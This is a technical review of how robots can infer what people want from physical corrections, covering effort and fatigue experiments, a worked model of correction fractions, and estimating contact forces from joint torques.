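Saving energy does not seem to influence every decision that involves movement. Saleri Lunazzi and colleagues had 31 people watch tokens jump one by one from a central circle into two others, guess which of the two would end up with more, and answer by reaching to a target. In the reference condition, the target was 6 cm away and the reach took about 0.6 seconds. In the second condition, people had to reach 12 cm in nearly the same time, which took more energy. In the third, they reached 12 cm in about 1.1 seconds.

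The energetic reaches barely changed how long people took to decide, 1.09 seconds on average against 1.10. Ten people decided faster, eight decided more slowly and 13 did not change. Slow reaches had a more consistent effect, cutting the average to 1.03 seconds, with 14 people deciding faster and five more slowly. Those who decided faster were perhaps making up for the time they would lose on the movement.

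This is only limited evidence against effort as a reason for under-correction. Both answers required the same movement, so nobody could save energy by choosing differently, whereas a person can avoid all the effort of correcting a robot by letting the error pass. The experiment also did not fully separate time from energy. Saleri Lunazzi and colleagues measured effort as energy divided by one plus the duration, which made the slow reaches and the reference reaches almost equal. Multiplying by one plus the duration gives roughly 55 joules for the reference reaches, 73 for the slow ones and 84 for the fast ones, so the slow reaches took about a third more energy as well as more time. The mixed response to the fast reaches still counts against any simple rule that people speed up or slow down their decisions to save energy.

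### How exertion changes the price

In the experiments so far, people could rest often or did only light work. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020) deliberately tired their participants. Participants squeezed a grip sensor on a scale where 100 stood for 80 per cent of their maximum force. They first made 170 choices between a guaranteed squeeze at one level and a coin toss between a harder squeeze and none. Then they squeezed at level 80 until they failed at least three quarters of their attempts, and after that they alternated between choosing and squeezing.

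Hogan and colleagues model the cost of a squeeze at level $x$ as $x^p$. In the 20 people they analysed, the exponent averaged 1.39 at rest and rose by 0.49 after exertion. With these averages, a rested person would accept a guaranteed squeeze of up to level 49 to avoid a 50% chance of having to squeeze at level 80, and a tired person would accept up to level 55. Nine other people who made such choices twice, with no exhausting work in between, showed no significant change. In another control experiment with 17 people, the increase in effort cost persisted after a two-minute rest and a return to very light squeezing.

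The change varied widely around this average. Its standard deviation was 0.86, and the exponent fell in five of the 20 people. Hogan and colleagues had also excluded ten of their 30 recruits, either because these people had not learned what the effort levels felt like or because their choices looked random. Since every choice was between one effort and another, doubling the cost of all efforts would not have changed which option a person preferred. The experiment therefore shows only that hard efforts became more costly relative to light ones.

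Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, set effort against reward and followed fatigue from one choice to the next. In each of 216 trials, 36 people could either rest for five seconds and receive one credit or squeeze a grip sensor for 6, 8 or 10 credits. The squeeze required 30, 39 or 48 per cent of their maximum force. The model gives the value of working as

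$$V=G-s\,(F_r+F_u)\,E^2$$

where $G$ is the reward, $E$ the effort level and $s$ the person's dislike of effort when fresh. The two fatigue states start at 0.5 each. Recoverable fatigue, $F_r$, goes up by $aE$ after a squeeze and down by $cT$ after a rest of $T$ seconds, though never below its starting value. Unrecoverable fatigue, $F_u$, goes up by $bE$ after a squeeze and does not come down. Each person has their own values of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

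For example, the model codes a squeeze at 48 per cent of maximum force as effort level 4 and a reward of 6 credits as reward level 4. For someone with $s=0.1$, this offer is initially worth $4-0.1\times16=2.4$, well above the value of 1 for resting. Once total fatigue has doubled, the offer is worth 0.8, and the person is more likely to rest.

The model with both states explained people's choices better than models with only one or neither. It also best explained how 40 other people rated their tiredness from trial to trial. "Unrecoverable" means only that short rests did not reverse this fatigue during a task of about an hour. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that boredom or the time spent on the task could account for some of it.

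If people who correct robots tire in the same way, a short pause would restore some, but not all, of their willingness to push. Two people who have both worked for an hour could also differ a good deal in their willingness to push, depending on how recently each of them pushed hard.

### Losing strength and losing willingness

Fatigue can reduce both the force a person can produce and the force they are willing to produce. Both seem to have changed in the experiment by Hogan and colleagues. People's average force dropped by about 10 points on the effort scale during the first exhausting block and did not return to its initial level in later blocks. Those whose grip weakened fastest also showed the largest rise in the exponent. Some of that rise may reflect lost strength, because the scale was relative to each person's maximum force when fresh, so level 80 took a larger share of a tired hand's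 remaining strength.

The experiment by Müller and colleagues more clearly separates a loss of willingness from a loss of strength. The forces were low enough that participants reached them on more than 96.8 per cent of trials. In an earlier task, in which only one choice in ten led to an actual squeeze or rest, participants had accepted at least 95.4 per cent of the same offers. In the main task they increasingly turned these offers down, although they could still produce the required force.

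Fatigue can put people off hard efforts more than easy ones. In *The Impact of Cognitive and Physical Effort Exertion on Physical Effort Decisions* (van As, Beckers and colleagues, 2021), 20 students did 45 minutes of handgrip exercise and then accepted or rejected 125 offers of rewards for squeezing. They did not accept significantly fewer offers overall than after watching a documentary, but their acceptance fell more steeply as the required force increased (odds ratio for the change in slope 0.37, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.74). Someone who has been correcting a robot all afternoon may therefore still adjust the position of a cup when the robot's arm moves easily, but leave a similar error uncorrected when the arm is stiff.

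The students did not show this change after 45 minutes of a demanding memory task. But they reported similar physical tiredness after the memory task and the handgrip exercise, so van As and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions about the separate effects of physical and mental fatigue.

The same weak press can result from lost strength or lost willingness. The noisily rational model represents lost strength by removing the hardest pushes from a person's choice set, and lost willingness by keeping those pushes available but increasing their effort penalty.

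### Guiding a robot arm by hand

People who teach robots by hand may spend hours moving the arm. The usual method, gravity compensation, still leaves them to speed the arm up, steer it and slow it down. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (Tuma, Monetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller, developed at the robot maker KUKA, that helps with this work. It estimates the force of the hand from torque sensors in the joints and converts that force into a target speed in the same direction. The motors then drive the arm towards that speed.

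Sixteen people tried two versions of this controller and two existing ones, including gravity compensation. In one task they traced a rectangle with a pen, and in the other they moved a pen between two boxes 60 cm apart, in time with a metronome. Tuma and colleagues measured effort as mechanical work,

$$W=\int f(t)\,v(t)\,dt$$

where $v$ is the speed of the hand in the direction of the force. This is not the same as any of the three measures above. A person who holds a cup still against a spring does no mechanical work, however tired their arm becomes.

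In the metronome task, average work fell from 222 joules with gravity compensation to 184 with the basic version of active support. People varied so much that the differences between controllers in raw joules were not statistically significant, but they became significant when Tuma and colleagues expressed each result as a share of the person's total across all four controllers. This comparison is reasonable because everyone used every controller. With the two tasks combined, work done with gravity compensation made up 26.3 per cent of a person's total, and work done with basic active support made up 23.6 per cent. But nearly all of the saving came from the fast movements. Tracing the rectangle took 21.1 joules with gravity compensation and 20.8 with support, and a small, careful correction is more like tracing than like swinging the arm to a beat.

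The part of the controller that sets the target speed also would not help someone press the cup towards the table. It ignores vertical forces because small errors in compensating for the arm's weight would look like a person pushing up or down. Even if it did help, it might encourage slacking, in which people do less because the robot does more.

Removing the physical work can make teaching harder in other ways. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, steering it with a joystick or making hand gestures in the air. They rated the joystick the least physically demanding, at an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they rated its mental demand at 3.9, compared with 1.7 for hand guiding, and its frustration at 3.6, compared with 2.1. Teaching the robot to touch a point with a probe took 39 seconds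 with the joystick and 20 by hand. All the participants said hand guiding was the easiest method.

The exact ratings mean little with only eight people, but the pattern is plausible. Someone who wants the cup lower may prefer to push with 12 newtons for a second than to work out which buttons to press. An effort penalty that counts only force leaves out this mental effort, so it would predict that people always correct more fully with a joystick.

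None of the studies described here measured whether people's corrections of a robot become smaller during a session. Tuma and colleagues give fatigue as a reason for developing active support, but did not measure tiredness or how effort changed over time. Vanc and colleagues report average ratings and durations, but not how these changed within a session. The grip experiments make shrinking corrections plausible, especially where the arm is stiff, but practice could have the opposite effect. Vanc and colleagues observed that when people repeated a demonstration, their later attempts were usually more direct and reliable.

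An experimenter could test this by having a robot repeat the same error throughout a long session and measuring people's maximum strength at intervals. If the presses shrank while strength held steady, reduced willingness would be a more likely explanation than reduced strength. The experimenter would still need to ask people what they wanted, because someone whose presses shrink from 12 cm to 8 cm may be tired of pushing or may have got used to a higher cup.

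## How much one correction reveals: a worked model

A small model shows why a weak push is hard to interpret. It is only an illustration, and its numbers make the arithmetic easy rather than describe anyone in particular. A robot carries a cup $e=10$ cm higher than a person would like. The person lowers it by a distance $d$, which they choose to minimise

$$w(e-d)^2+\lambda d^2$$

The weight $w$ expresses how much the person cares about the height, and $\lambda$ how much they dislike pushing. If the arm gives way like a spring, the force grows in proportion to the distance, so a squared distance stands for a squared force. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

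$$-2w(e-d)+2\lambda d=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=ke,\quad k=\frac{w}{w+\lambda}$$

This $k$ is the correction fraction. When $w=\lambda$, it is one half, and the person lowers the cup by 5 cm. If fatigue doubles $\lambda$, the fraction falls to a third, and the person lowers the cup by only 3.3 cm. A robot that still assumes $k=1/2$ will infer an error of 6.7 cm, twice the correction, and leave the cup 3.3 cm too high.

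Similar cost functions appear in other work. Losey and colleagues use the same squared effort penalty, and Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, use $\beta(s-r)^2+(1-\beta)r^2$ for a target $s$ and a response $r$. Their $\beta$ equals $k$ when nothing is uncertain. One hypothesis in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) is also that people trade precision against effort when correcting a robot.

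A fraction of one half is low for light movements. In this model, the 3 and 16 per cent that people left uncorrected in the dumbbell experiment by Acerbi and colleagues would correspond to $\lambda/w$ of about 0.03 and 0.19.

### One push, many explanations

The robot measures $d$ but needs $e$, and $d=ke$ is one equation with two unknowns. A 5 cm push could come from someone who wants 5 cm and doesn't mind pushing at all, someone who wants 10 cm and has $\lambda=w$, or someone who wants 20 cm and has $\lambda=3w$. A better force sensor would not help the robot tell these people apart. The robot could assume a typical value of $k$, but then the assumption, not the push, would determine which of the three it chose.

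Misperception adds a third unknown. Someone sitting low in a chair might think the cup is only 5 cm too high and correct the full 5 cm. Straub and colleagues simulated people who stop short either to save effort or because they expect targets to be close. When the researchers tried to infer both the effort penalty and the expected distance from the responses, the two estimates were strongly correlated. In 100 simulated datasets, the typical error in the expected distance was about 0.9 for true values between 2 and 5, compared with about 0.3 in similar simulations without an effort penalty.

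The same ambiguity arises in real data. In *Learning vs. minding*, Healy, Berniker and Ahmed (2023) reanalysed an experiment in which a robot pushed people's hands sideways as they reached, with a force that grew with their speed. After long practice, older adults still strayed 1.20 cm from a straight path and younger adults 0.55 cm, which researchers had taken as a sign that older adults learned less. Healy and colleagues fitted a model that penalised both error and effort and included how much of the force each group had learned to anticipate. The younger adults' paths were consistent with anticipating anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent of the force, and the older adults' with 60 to 85 per cent. Both groups may have learned equally well, with the older adults less willing to make the effort to straighten their paths.

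An experimenter can separate the explanations by changing one of them and holding the others fixed. In a simulation by Straub and colleagues, 45 trials with a clear target and 45 with a blurred one were enough to separate the effort cost from the person's expectations, but 90 trials at a single level of blur were not. For the cup, the robot could halve its stiffness and repeat the same error. Each centimetre would then take half the force, so $\lambda$ would fall to a quarter of its value. The person with $\lambda=w$ would lower the cup by 8 cm, someone who wanted 20 cm would lower it by 11.4 cm, and someone who wanted 5 cm would still lower it by 5 cm.

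This inference works only because the model specifies how people turn what they want into pushes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that without any assumption about how rational a person is, even watching them in many tasks may not reveal what they want.

### Noise and a wrong fraction

Suppose the robot does know $k$, but the push varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Dividing the push by $k$ also divides the noise by $k$:

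$$\hat e=\frac{d}{k},\qquad \text{standard deviation of }\hat e=\frac{\sigma}{k}$$

Noise of 1 cm in the push becomes 2 cm in the estimate at $k=1/2$ and 3 cm at $k=1/3$. For small errors, the robot may do better to treat the push as the full correction. If the cup is 3 cm too high and $k=1/2$, this leaves the robot off by 1.5 cm on average, and the 1 cm of noise brings its typical error to 1.8 cm. Doubling the push removes the bias but gives a typical error of 2 cm. If the cup is 10 cm too high, doubling is much better, with a typical error of 2 cm instead of 5.1 cm.

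The kind of noise also matters. Straub and colleagues assume that the noise in a response is proportional to its size. If the noise is 10 per cent of the push, the estimate is off by 10 per cent of $e$ whatever the value of $k$, and weak pushes are no harder to interpret than strong ones. A slipping hand or a poor sensor probably adds noise that does not shrink with the push.

If the robot assumes a fraction $\hat k$ while the true one is $k$, its estimate is $ke/\hat k$, so a fraction that is 10 per cent too high makes the estimate about 9 per cent too low. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small mistakes about people can have much larger effects in the worst case. For any set of observed actions, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes, but whose actions lead it to infer a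 badly wrong objective. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot observed.

More reassuringly, Hong and colleagues also prove that the error from a wrong model is limited under one condition. If the logarithm of an action's probability curves downward by at least a constant $c$ as the objective's weights change, the expected squared error in the weights is at most $2/c$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The cup model with bell-shaped noise meets the condition, with $e$ in place of the weights and $c=k^2/\sigma^2$. Halving $k$ makes the limit four times larger, so a wrong model can cause larger errors when people correct only a little.

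### What a second push adds

Suppose the robot keeps the cup where the first push left it, and the person pushes again. The remaining error is $(1-k)e$, so the two pushes are

$$d_1=ke,\qquad d_2=k(1-k)e$$

Their ratio gives $k=1-d_2/d_1$, and substituting this into the first equation gives

$$e=\frac{d_1^2}{d_1-d_2}$$

From pushes of 5 and 2.5 cm, the robot can infer a desired change of 10 cm without knowing $k$ in advance. This is a simple case of Li and colleagues' more general point that several corrections considered together may contain more information than each one alone. The inference works only if the robot holds the first change. If the cup springs back to its old height, the person faces the same 10 cm gap again and the second push repeats the first.

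The robot has to measure the second push accurately. If it measures 3 cm instead of 2.5, the estimate rises to 12.5 cm. The formula multiplies a small error in the second push by about $1/k^2$, which is 4 at $k=1/2$ and 9 at $k=1/3$. If the robot knew $k$ and used only the first push, it would multiply an error in that push by only 2 or 3.

The person must also remove the same fraction of the remaining distance with each push. If $\lambda$ doubles after the first push, the second removes only a third of the remaining 5 cm. The pushes are then 5 and 1.67 cm, and the robot's estimate of the total correction falls to 7.5 cm. The robot interprets the smaller second push as a sign that the correction is nearly complete, so it calculates that 0.8 cm remains when the true distance is 3.3 cm.

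Ecologists use the same arithmetic to count animals. *Effectiveness of removals of the invasive lionfish* assumes that divers catch a fixed fraction of the fish left on a reef for each unit of effort. So if two dives of equal effort bring in 50 fish and then 25, the reef started with 100. In *Estimating densities of larval Salmonflies (Pteronarcys californica) through multiple pass removal*, researchers collected the skins that the insects shed along rivers. They warn that two-pass estimates can be biased if the chance of finding a skin changes between passes, so they made a third pass on 19 occasions to check.

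A third push would give the robot a similar check. If the person corrects a constant fraction of the remaining distance each time, pushes of 5 and 1.67 cm should be followed by one of 0.56 cm. A person whose $\lambda$ doubled after the first push and stayed there would push 1.11 cm. The robot could then recognise that something had changed, although a person who had changed their mind about the height might push the same distances.

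### A cost of stepping in

So far the person corrects every error, however small. In practice they may have to put down a newspaper and reach across a table before they can push at all. Let $c$ be this fixed cost of stepping in. If the person does nothing, the error costs them $we^2$. If they make the best push, error and effort together cost $w\lambda e^2/(w+\lambda)$. They step in only if the saving is larger than $c$:

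$$\frac{w^2e^2}{w+\lambda}>c$$

With $w=\lambda=1$ and $c=8$, the person ignores any error below 4 cm. If $\lambda$ doubles, the threshold rises to 4.9 cm. When nobody touches the robot, it can infer at most that the error is below the threshold, and only if the person was watching and the robot's values for $w$, $\lambda$ and $c$ are roughly right.

The fixed cost also limits the two-push estimate. Someone who starts with an error of 10 cm pushes 5 cm, then 2.5 cm, and then accepts the last 2.5 cm. If the error is between 4 and 8 cm, they push only once, because the remaining half is too small to justify a second push. For these moderate errors, the robot still faces the ambiguity of a single push. This person also never deliberately moves the cup by less than 2 cm, so a displacement of 1 cm is more likely to be an accident.

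Wang and colleagues observe that most learning methods learn from a correction once it has happened, without modelling why or when the person chose to intervene. An exception they mention is work by Korkmaz and Bıyık that predicts both when and how a person will intervene.

### When the robot amplifies every push

A robot that assumes $k=1/2$ could simply double every push. If the person knows about the doubling, they choose $d$ to minimise

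$$w(e-2d)^2+\lambda d^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d=\frac{2we}{4w+\lambda}$$

With $w=\lambda$, they push 4 cm and the robot moves the cup 8 cm. This is closer to what they want than the 5 cm they would have achieved alone, but the cup still ends up 2 cm too high. They also push less than before, which is a mild form of slacking.

Now suppose that pushing takes almost no effort and that the person doesn't know the robot doubles each push. The cup starts 30 cm above the table, and the person wants it at 20. They push it down the full 10 cm, and the robot lowers it by 20, to a height of 10 cm. When they push it back up by 10 cm, the robot doubles that too and returns the cup to 30. The cup will keep jumping between these two heights as long as neither of them adapts. A robot that moves the cup only as far as the person pushes it can't get into this loop, because each push reduces the remaining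 error without overshooting.

The robot can therefore make a larger error by underestimating $k$ than by overestimating it. If it overestimates $k$, it moves the cup too little, but it can never be off by more than the original 10 cm. If it underestimates $k$, it moves the cup too far, and the overshoot has no such limit. A robot that assumes $k=1/10$ would respond to a full 10 cm push by trying to lower the cup by a metre. Moving the cup too little would be the worse mistake if the cup were about to hit a shelf, but the person could still push again in the same direction.

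*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves a related result for any situation in which a person and a robot share a payoff. A literal person pursues the objective directly, while a pedagogic person takes the literal robot's learning into account. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic. In the cup model, the literal robot doubles pushes, which is the best response to someone who ignores the doubling and corrects half the error. The pedagogic robot expects a 4 cm push for a 10 cm error, so it multiplies pushes by 2.5.

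| Person | Robot multiplies by | Push | Cup moves | Error² + push² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for doubling | 2.5 | 4 cm | 10 cm | 16 |
| Allows for doubling | 2 | 4 cm | 8 cm | 20 |
| Ignores the robot's response | 2 | 5 cm | 10 cm | 25 |
| Ignores the robot's response | 2.5 | 5 cm | 12.5 cm | 31.25 |

The losses rise in the order that Milli and Dragan prove for all such games. They are greatest when the robot expects the person to take its learning into account and the person doesn't.

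They also tested this with data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. Some knew that a learner would watch their route. A pedagogic robot inferred the safe colours no better than a literal one, even from people who were trying to teach. The pedagogic model fitted only 70 per cent of those people better than the literal one did. The task involved no force, so the result supports the general caution more than any particular multiplier for pushes.

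Updating the multiplier after every round would not solve the problem. Suppose the person learns that the robot now multiplies by 2.5. They reduce their push to 3.4 cm, the robot raises its multiplier to 2.9, and they push less again. With $w=\lambda$, each round changes the multiplier from $g$ to $g+1/g$, so it grows without limit. The cup gets closer to the right height for this person, but the robot becomes more dangerous for anyone else who pushes it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) suggests that when one wrong assumption about people does less damage than another, the designer can deliberately err towards it. For the cup, that would usually mean assuming a somewhat higher $k$ than the best guess.

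### What the results depend on

The constant fraction comes from squaring both the error and the effort. If the penalty for the remaining error is instead $v$ per centimetre, while effort stays squared, the best push is $v/(2\lambda)$, or the whole error if that is smaller. With $v=10$ and $\lambda=1$, the person pushes 5 cm whether the cup is 10 or 40 cm too high. If they push 5 cm twice, the two-push formula divides by zero.

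If the penalty for error is squared and effort is proportional to the size of the push, people stop at the same distance from their goal every time and have no reason to push again. Then $d_2=0$, and the formula gives the first push as the full correction they wanted.

Straub and colleagues compared seven cost functions on one example participant from each of three tasks, and no single function clearly fitted best in all three. For a person reproducing forces of 10 to 160 newtons, the best fit was a cost function that combined proportional error with squared effort. For a person throwing bean bags, a function that treated overshooting and undershooting differently had a slight advantage. The comparison was inconclusive for a person sliding a virtual puck.

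The model also assumes that the robot knows which direction the person wants the cup to move. Suppose the person wants it 10 cm lower and 10 cm further left, but pushing sideways is harder, so $k$ is a half downwards and a third to the left. They move it 5 cm down and 3.3 cm left. Doubling this correction gives 10 cm down but only 6.7 cm left, so the robot gets both the direction and the distance wrong. If the person instead moved the cup sideways by accident, doubling the correction also doubles that error.

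Finally, the person in the model treats each push as if it were the last. Some research on movement supports this. *Computational neurorehabilitation* (Reinkensmeyer, Burdet and colleagues, 2016) describes adaptation to new forces as a greedy process, in which the motor system reduces a combination of error and effort from one movement to the next. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* reports a similar account of how people adjust their walking to an assistive force. But those models concern gradual adaptation over repeated movements, and a person deciding how to correct a cup may well think ahead.

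Someone who plans two pushes and cares only about the final height would make them equal, because that takes the least effort. With $w=\lambda$ they push 3.3 cm twice, so the two-push formula again divides by zero. If they also care about the height between the pushes, they push 6 cm and then 2 cm, and the formula gives 9 cm instead of 10.

A robot can also go wrong by assuming that a person plans further ahead than they do. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they are a noisily rational planner concludes that they value the larger reward barely more than the smaller one. In the cup example, such a robot might treat a short-sighted person's small first push as the first step of a plan, and lower the cup further than they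 wanted.

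## What the robot can feel through the contact

The worked model assumed that the robot measures each push exactly. Most robot arms have no sensor where the person pushes, so they have to infer the force of the push from the torques, or turning forces, in their joints. Any error in the inferred force grows when the robot divides that force by the correction fraction to estimate what the person wanted.

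### Subtracting the robot from the measurement

An arm needs some torque at every joint just to hold itself up and follow its path. If the robot subtracts that amount from the torque it measures, the remainder should come from outside. In TATIC, Song and colleagues write this as

$$\hat\tau_{\text{ext}}=\tau_{\text{meas}}-\big(M(q)\,\ddot q+h(q,\dot q)\big)$$

where $q$ lists the joint angles and $M(q)$ is the arm's inertia. The term $h$ combines gravity, friction and the forces that moving joints exert on each other. The remainder depends on the contact force $f_c$ through

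$$\tau_{\text{ext}}=J_c^\top f_c$$

The Jacobian matrix $J_c$ contains the lever arms between the point of contact and the joints. If someone presses down with 12 newtons 60 cm horizontally from a joint, the remainder at that joint is 7.2 newton-metres.

The robot also has to locate the person's hand. A push loads the joints between the robot's base and the hand but hardly affects those further out. TATIC therefore finds the last joint with a clear remainder and places the hand on the segment after it. It then tries positions along that segment and keeps the one whose best-fitting force best accounts for the torques. To avoid reacting to noise, it registers a contact only when the combined remainder stays above a threshold for several samples in a row, so a very gentle or very short push may go undetected.

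The acceleration $\ddot q$ is awkward, because computing it from joint angles amplifies noise. The hand-guiding controller of Tuma and colleagues avoids it with a momentum observer:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{ext}}=L\Big[p-p_0-\int_0^t\big(\tau_J+\hat\tau_{\text{ext}}+C^\top\dot q-g\big)\,dt\Big]$$

Here $p=M(q)\dot q$ is the arm's momentum, $p_0$ its starting value, $\tau_J$ the measured joint torque and $g$ the torque due to gravity. The term $C^\top\dot q$ accounts for changes in the arm's inertia as it moves. Outside torque is positive here when it adds to the motors' torque. If a push gives the arm more momentum than the integral predicts, the bracket grows and the estimate rises until the two agree. A larger gain $L$ speeds this up. Tuma and colleagues then filter out most variation faster than five cycles a second, since people rarely control their movements faster than twice a second.

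### Errors that look like a push

Any error in the robot's model of itself ends up in the remainder, where it looks like force from a person's hand. Friction is a common cause of such errors. On arms without torque sensors, the robot has to estimate motor torque from electric current, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a sensor on the motor side of a gearbox with losses does not measure the same load as one on the far side. *FACTR 2* (2026) adds that errors in the model of friction, gravity and inertia strongly affect such estimates, and that many of these effects depend on how the arm has just been moving.

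Good torque sensors reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *ForceHarness*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated contact forces from the joint torques of a Franka arm. The noise was only about 0.03 newtons when the arm stood still, but the estimate drifted by about 2 newtons as the arm moved towards a surface. Filtering can't remove an error that changes this slowly, so they reset the estimate to zero with the arm at rest, shortly before each contact. Their robot can do this because it decides when to touch something. A robot that a person may push at any moment can't schedule the reset, and if it resets during a push, it will subtract the person's force along with the drift.

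An unknown load is harder to recognise. Suppose someone pours 300 grams of coffee into a cup that the robot's model treats as empty. The coffee pulls down with 2.9 newtons, much like a person pressing lightly without letting up. On an arm with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, it also lowers the cup by 3 cm.

In *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control*, Jaszczuk, Perdikaris and Figueroa (2026) tried to tell loads from pushes by combining the last quarter of a second of force data with a 3D scan of the scene. They tested the system on more than an hour of data from three people. For vertical pushes without a load, it was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a detector that used only force thresholds. For vertical pushes with a load, the figures were 95 and 54 per cent.

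Part of that gap arose because the comparison method, which Jaszczuk and colleagues had adapted from one for detecting loads, was weak. In simulation, a network trained on force alone reached 91.5 per cent overall, and one trained on force and vision reached 97.4. Adding vision also introduced some errors when people held their hands near the arm without pushing it. In those cases the combined system was wrong about 4 per cent of the time, while the force detector made no mistakes.

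A wrong gravity model has the same effect as a wrong load, so the controller of Tuma and colleagues ignores vertical forces. The controller also reduces its support in some poses, such as when the arm is almost straight, because a force along a straight arm produces hardly any torque at the joints.

### Joint torques or a wrist sensor

A force sensor at the wrist needs no model of the rest of the arm. But its reading includes the weight of the gripper and the cup, plus the force needed to accelerate them, so the extra coffee would distort this reading too. It also can't detect a push on the forearm. Joint torque sensors detect contact anywhere along the arm, but *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) notes that manufacturers have to build them into the joints and that they depend on an accurate model of the arm's dynamics. A wrist sensor can be added later, though Tuma and colleagues consider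 good ones expensive relative to the robots that would use them.

*Fine Robotic Manipulation without Force/Torque Sensor* (2023) compared force estimates with a force sensor's readings during slow movements. A momentum observer's typical error was 4.1 to 5.6 newtons, depending on direction. A trained neural network reduced this to between 2.2 and 2.3 newtons. These figures come from one robot and one version of the observer, but an error of 5 newtons would be over 40 per cent of the 12-newton press.

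To infer a force from joint torques, the robot must also make assumptions about the contact. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2025) treat the contact as a single force at one point on the centre line of an arm segment and ignore the segment's thickness, which they consider appropriate when the contact area is small. If someone grabs the gripper and twists it, a single force of this kind doesn't describe the contact well, but a six-axis wrist sensor measures twisting as well as force.

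### Why force is not effort

Even a perfect force sensor would not measure the person's effort. Takagi, Usai and colleagues (2018), in *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics*, keep the two apart in their model, where a wrist moves under the sum of its own motor command and the force from outside. Applied to an arm pressing on a robot, with downward as positive, the same idea gives

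$$u=f+m_a\ddot x-m_a g$$

where $u$ is the net force from the muscles, $f$ the force on the robot, $g$ now the acceleration due to gravity and $m_a$ the share of the arm's mass that the hand has to carry.

Suppose the part of the arm's weight that rests on the hand is 1.5 kg, or about 15 newtons. A person who presses the cup down with 12 newtons can use that weight, and their muscles only have to hold up the remaining 3 newtons. To push the cup up with 12 newtons, their muscles have to supply 27. The robot measures 12 newtons of force in both cases. It also measures a press when a tired person rests an arm on it with almost no effort, but measures nothing when they hold the arm just above it, ready to push.

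The muscles on opposite sides of a joint can pull against each other. This stiffens the arm and takes effort, but the forces cancel out before they reach the robot. Takagi and colleagues therefore measured effort from the electrical activity of a pair of opposing wrist muscles.

Some of the force that does reach the robot goes into moving it. Under the impedance rule from the first section, the force has to accelerate the apparent mass, overcome the damping and stretch the spring. If an arm has a damping of 40 newton-seconds per metre and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and a person lowers the cup smoothly by 12 cm in one second, the cup moves at about 22 cm per second halfway down. At that point the person needs 9 newtons against the damping and 6 against the spring, 15 in total. At the bottom, where the cup is at rest, they need only 12 newtons to hold the spring stretched. If the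 robot divided the peak force by the stiffness, it would infer a push of 15 cm rather than 12.

The same steady force also produces different displacements depending on the arm's stiffness. A force of 12 newtons lowers the cup by 12 cm at a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, but by only 3 cm at 400. Sun and colleagues measured 750 to 1,000 newtons per metre on their Franka arm with its standard controller. On that arm, 12 newtons would move the cup by 12 to 16 mm, and moving it 12 cm would take at least 90 newtons. A robot that infers what people want from displacement alone would conclude that people correcting stiffer robot arms want smaller changes.

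### How people read each other's goals by touch

People face a similar problem when they carry a table together and have to work out through their hands where the other person is going. Takagi and colleagues studied this with 14 pairs. A curtain separated the partners, who each moved a cursor with one wrist to follow the same moving target. In some trials, a hard, medium or soft virtual spring connected their wrists, with a stiffness of 17.2, 1.7 or 0.3 newton-metres per radian. If the wrists were 10 degrees apart, these springs applied a torque of about 3, 0.3 or 0.05 newton-metres.

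The worse partner in each pair improved more with the hard spring than with the medium or soft one. The better partner did about as well with every spring, but had to put in more effort with the hard and medium springs than when working alone.

Takagi and colleagues simulated the worse partner simply following the better one, and both partners did worse than they did alone and used far too much effort. In a second model, each person inferred the partner's target from the force and combined it with what they saw, but this model did not reproduce the effect of spring stiffness. The best model added noise to the inferred target, with more noise for softer springs.

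The amount of noise came from a separate test in which eight people followed a target they couldn't see. Their only guide was a spring between the target and the wrist, and their tracking errors were larger with softer springs. Takagi and colleagues conclude that softness makes the estimate of the goal poorer. But a stiff spring also pulls a relaxed hand closer to the target, so a smaller error need not mean a better estimate. All eight people also used the stiff spring first and the soft one last, so practice would have helped them with the soft spring, but fading attention could have made it look worse than it was.

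Takagi, Hirashima and colleagues extended the experiment to groups of two, three and four in *Individuals physically interacting in a group rapidly coordinate their movement* (2019). They connected every pair of hands with a spring of stiffness 100 newtons per metre, and varied how blurred the target looked to each person so that anyone could be the best or worst tracker in a given trial. Larger groups improved more on average. The better trackers did not get significantly worse, even when all their partners were worse trackers.

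This experiment tested the simpler, mechanical explanation more directly. In a simulation where people ignored the forces and the springs merely dragged their hands, poor partners made good trackers perform worse, and adding more poor partners increased the effect. The real groups did not show this. A model in which each person infers one shared target from the total force fitted the data better. If people could have told the partners' individual forces apart, they should have improved even more than they did. After the experiment, nobody could say how many partners they had been connected to.

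Other work makes the mechanical explanation harder to dismiss. *Haptic human–human interaction does not improve individual visuomotor adaptation* (Beckers, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij, 2020) reports an experiment with 80 people in which a stiffer spring again helped more during contact, especially for people with better partners. But people did perform worse when their partners' errors were more than about 30 to 39 per cent larger than their own, depending on the spring. Connected people also learned the task no better than people who practised alone. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the spring may gently guide people by correcting some of their errors for them.

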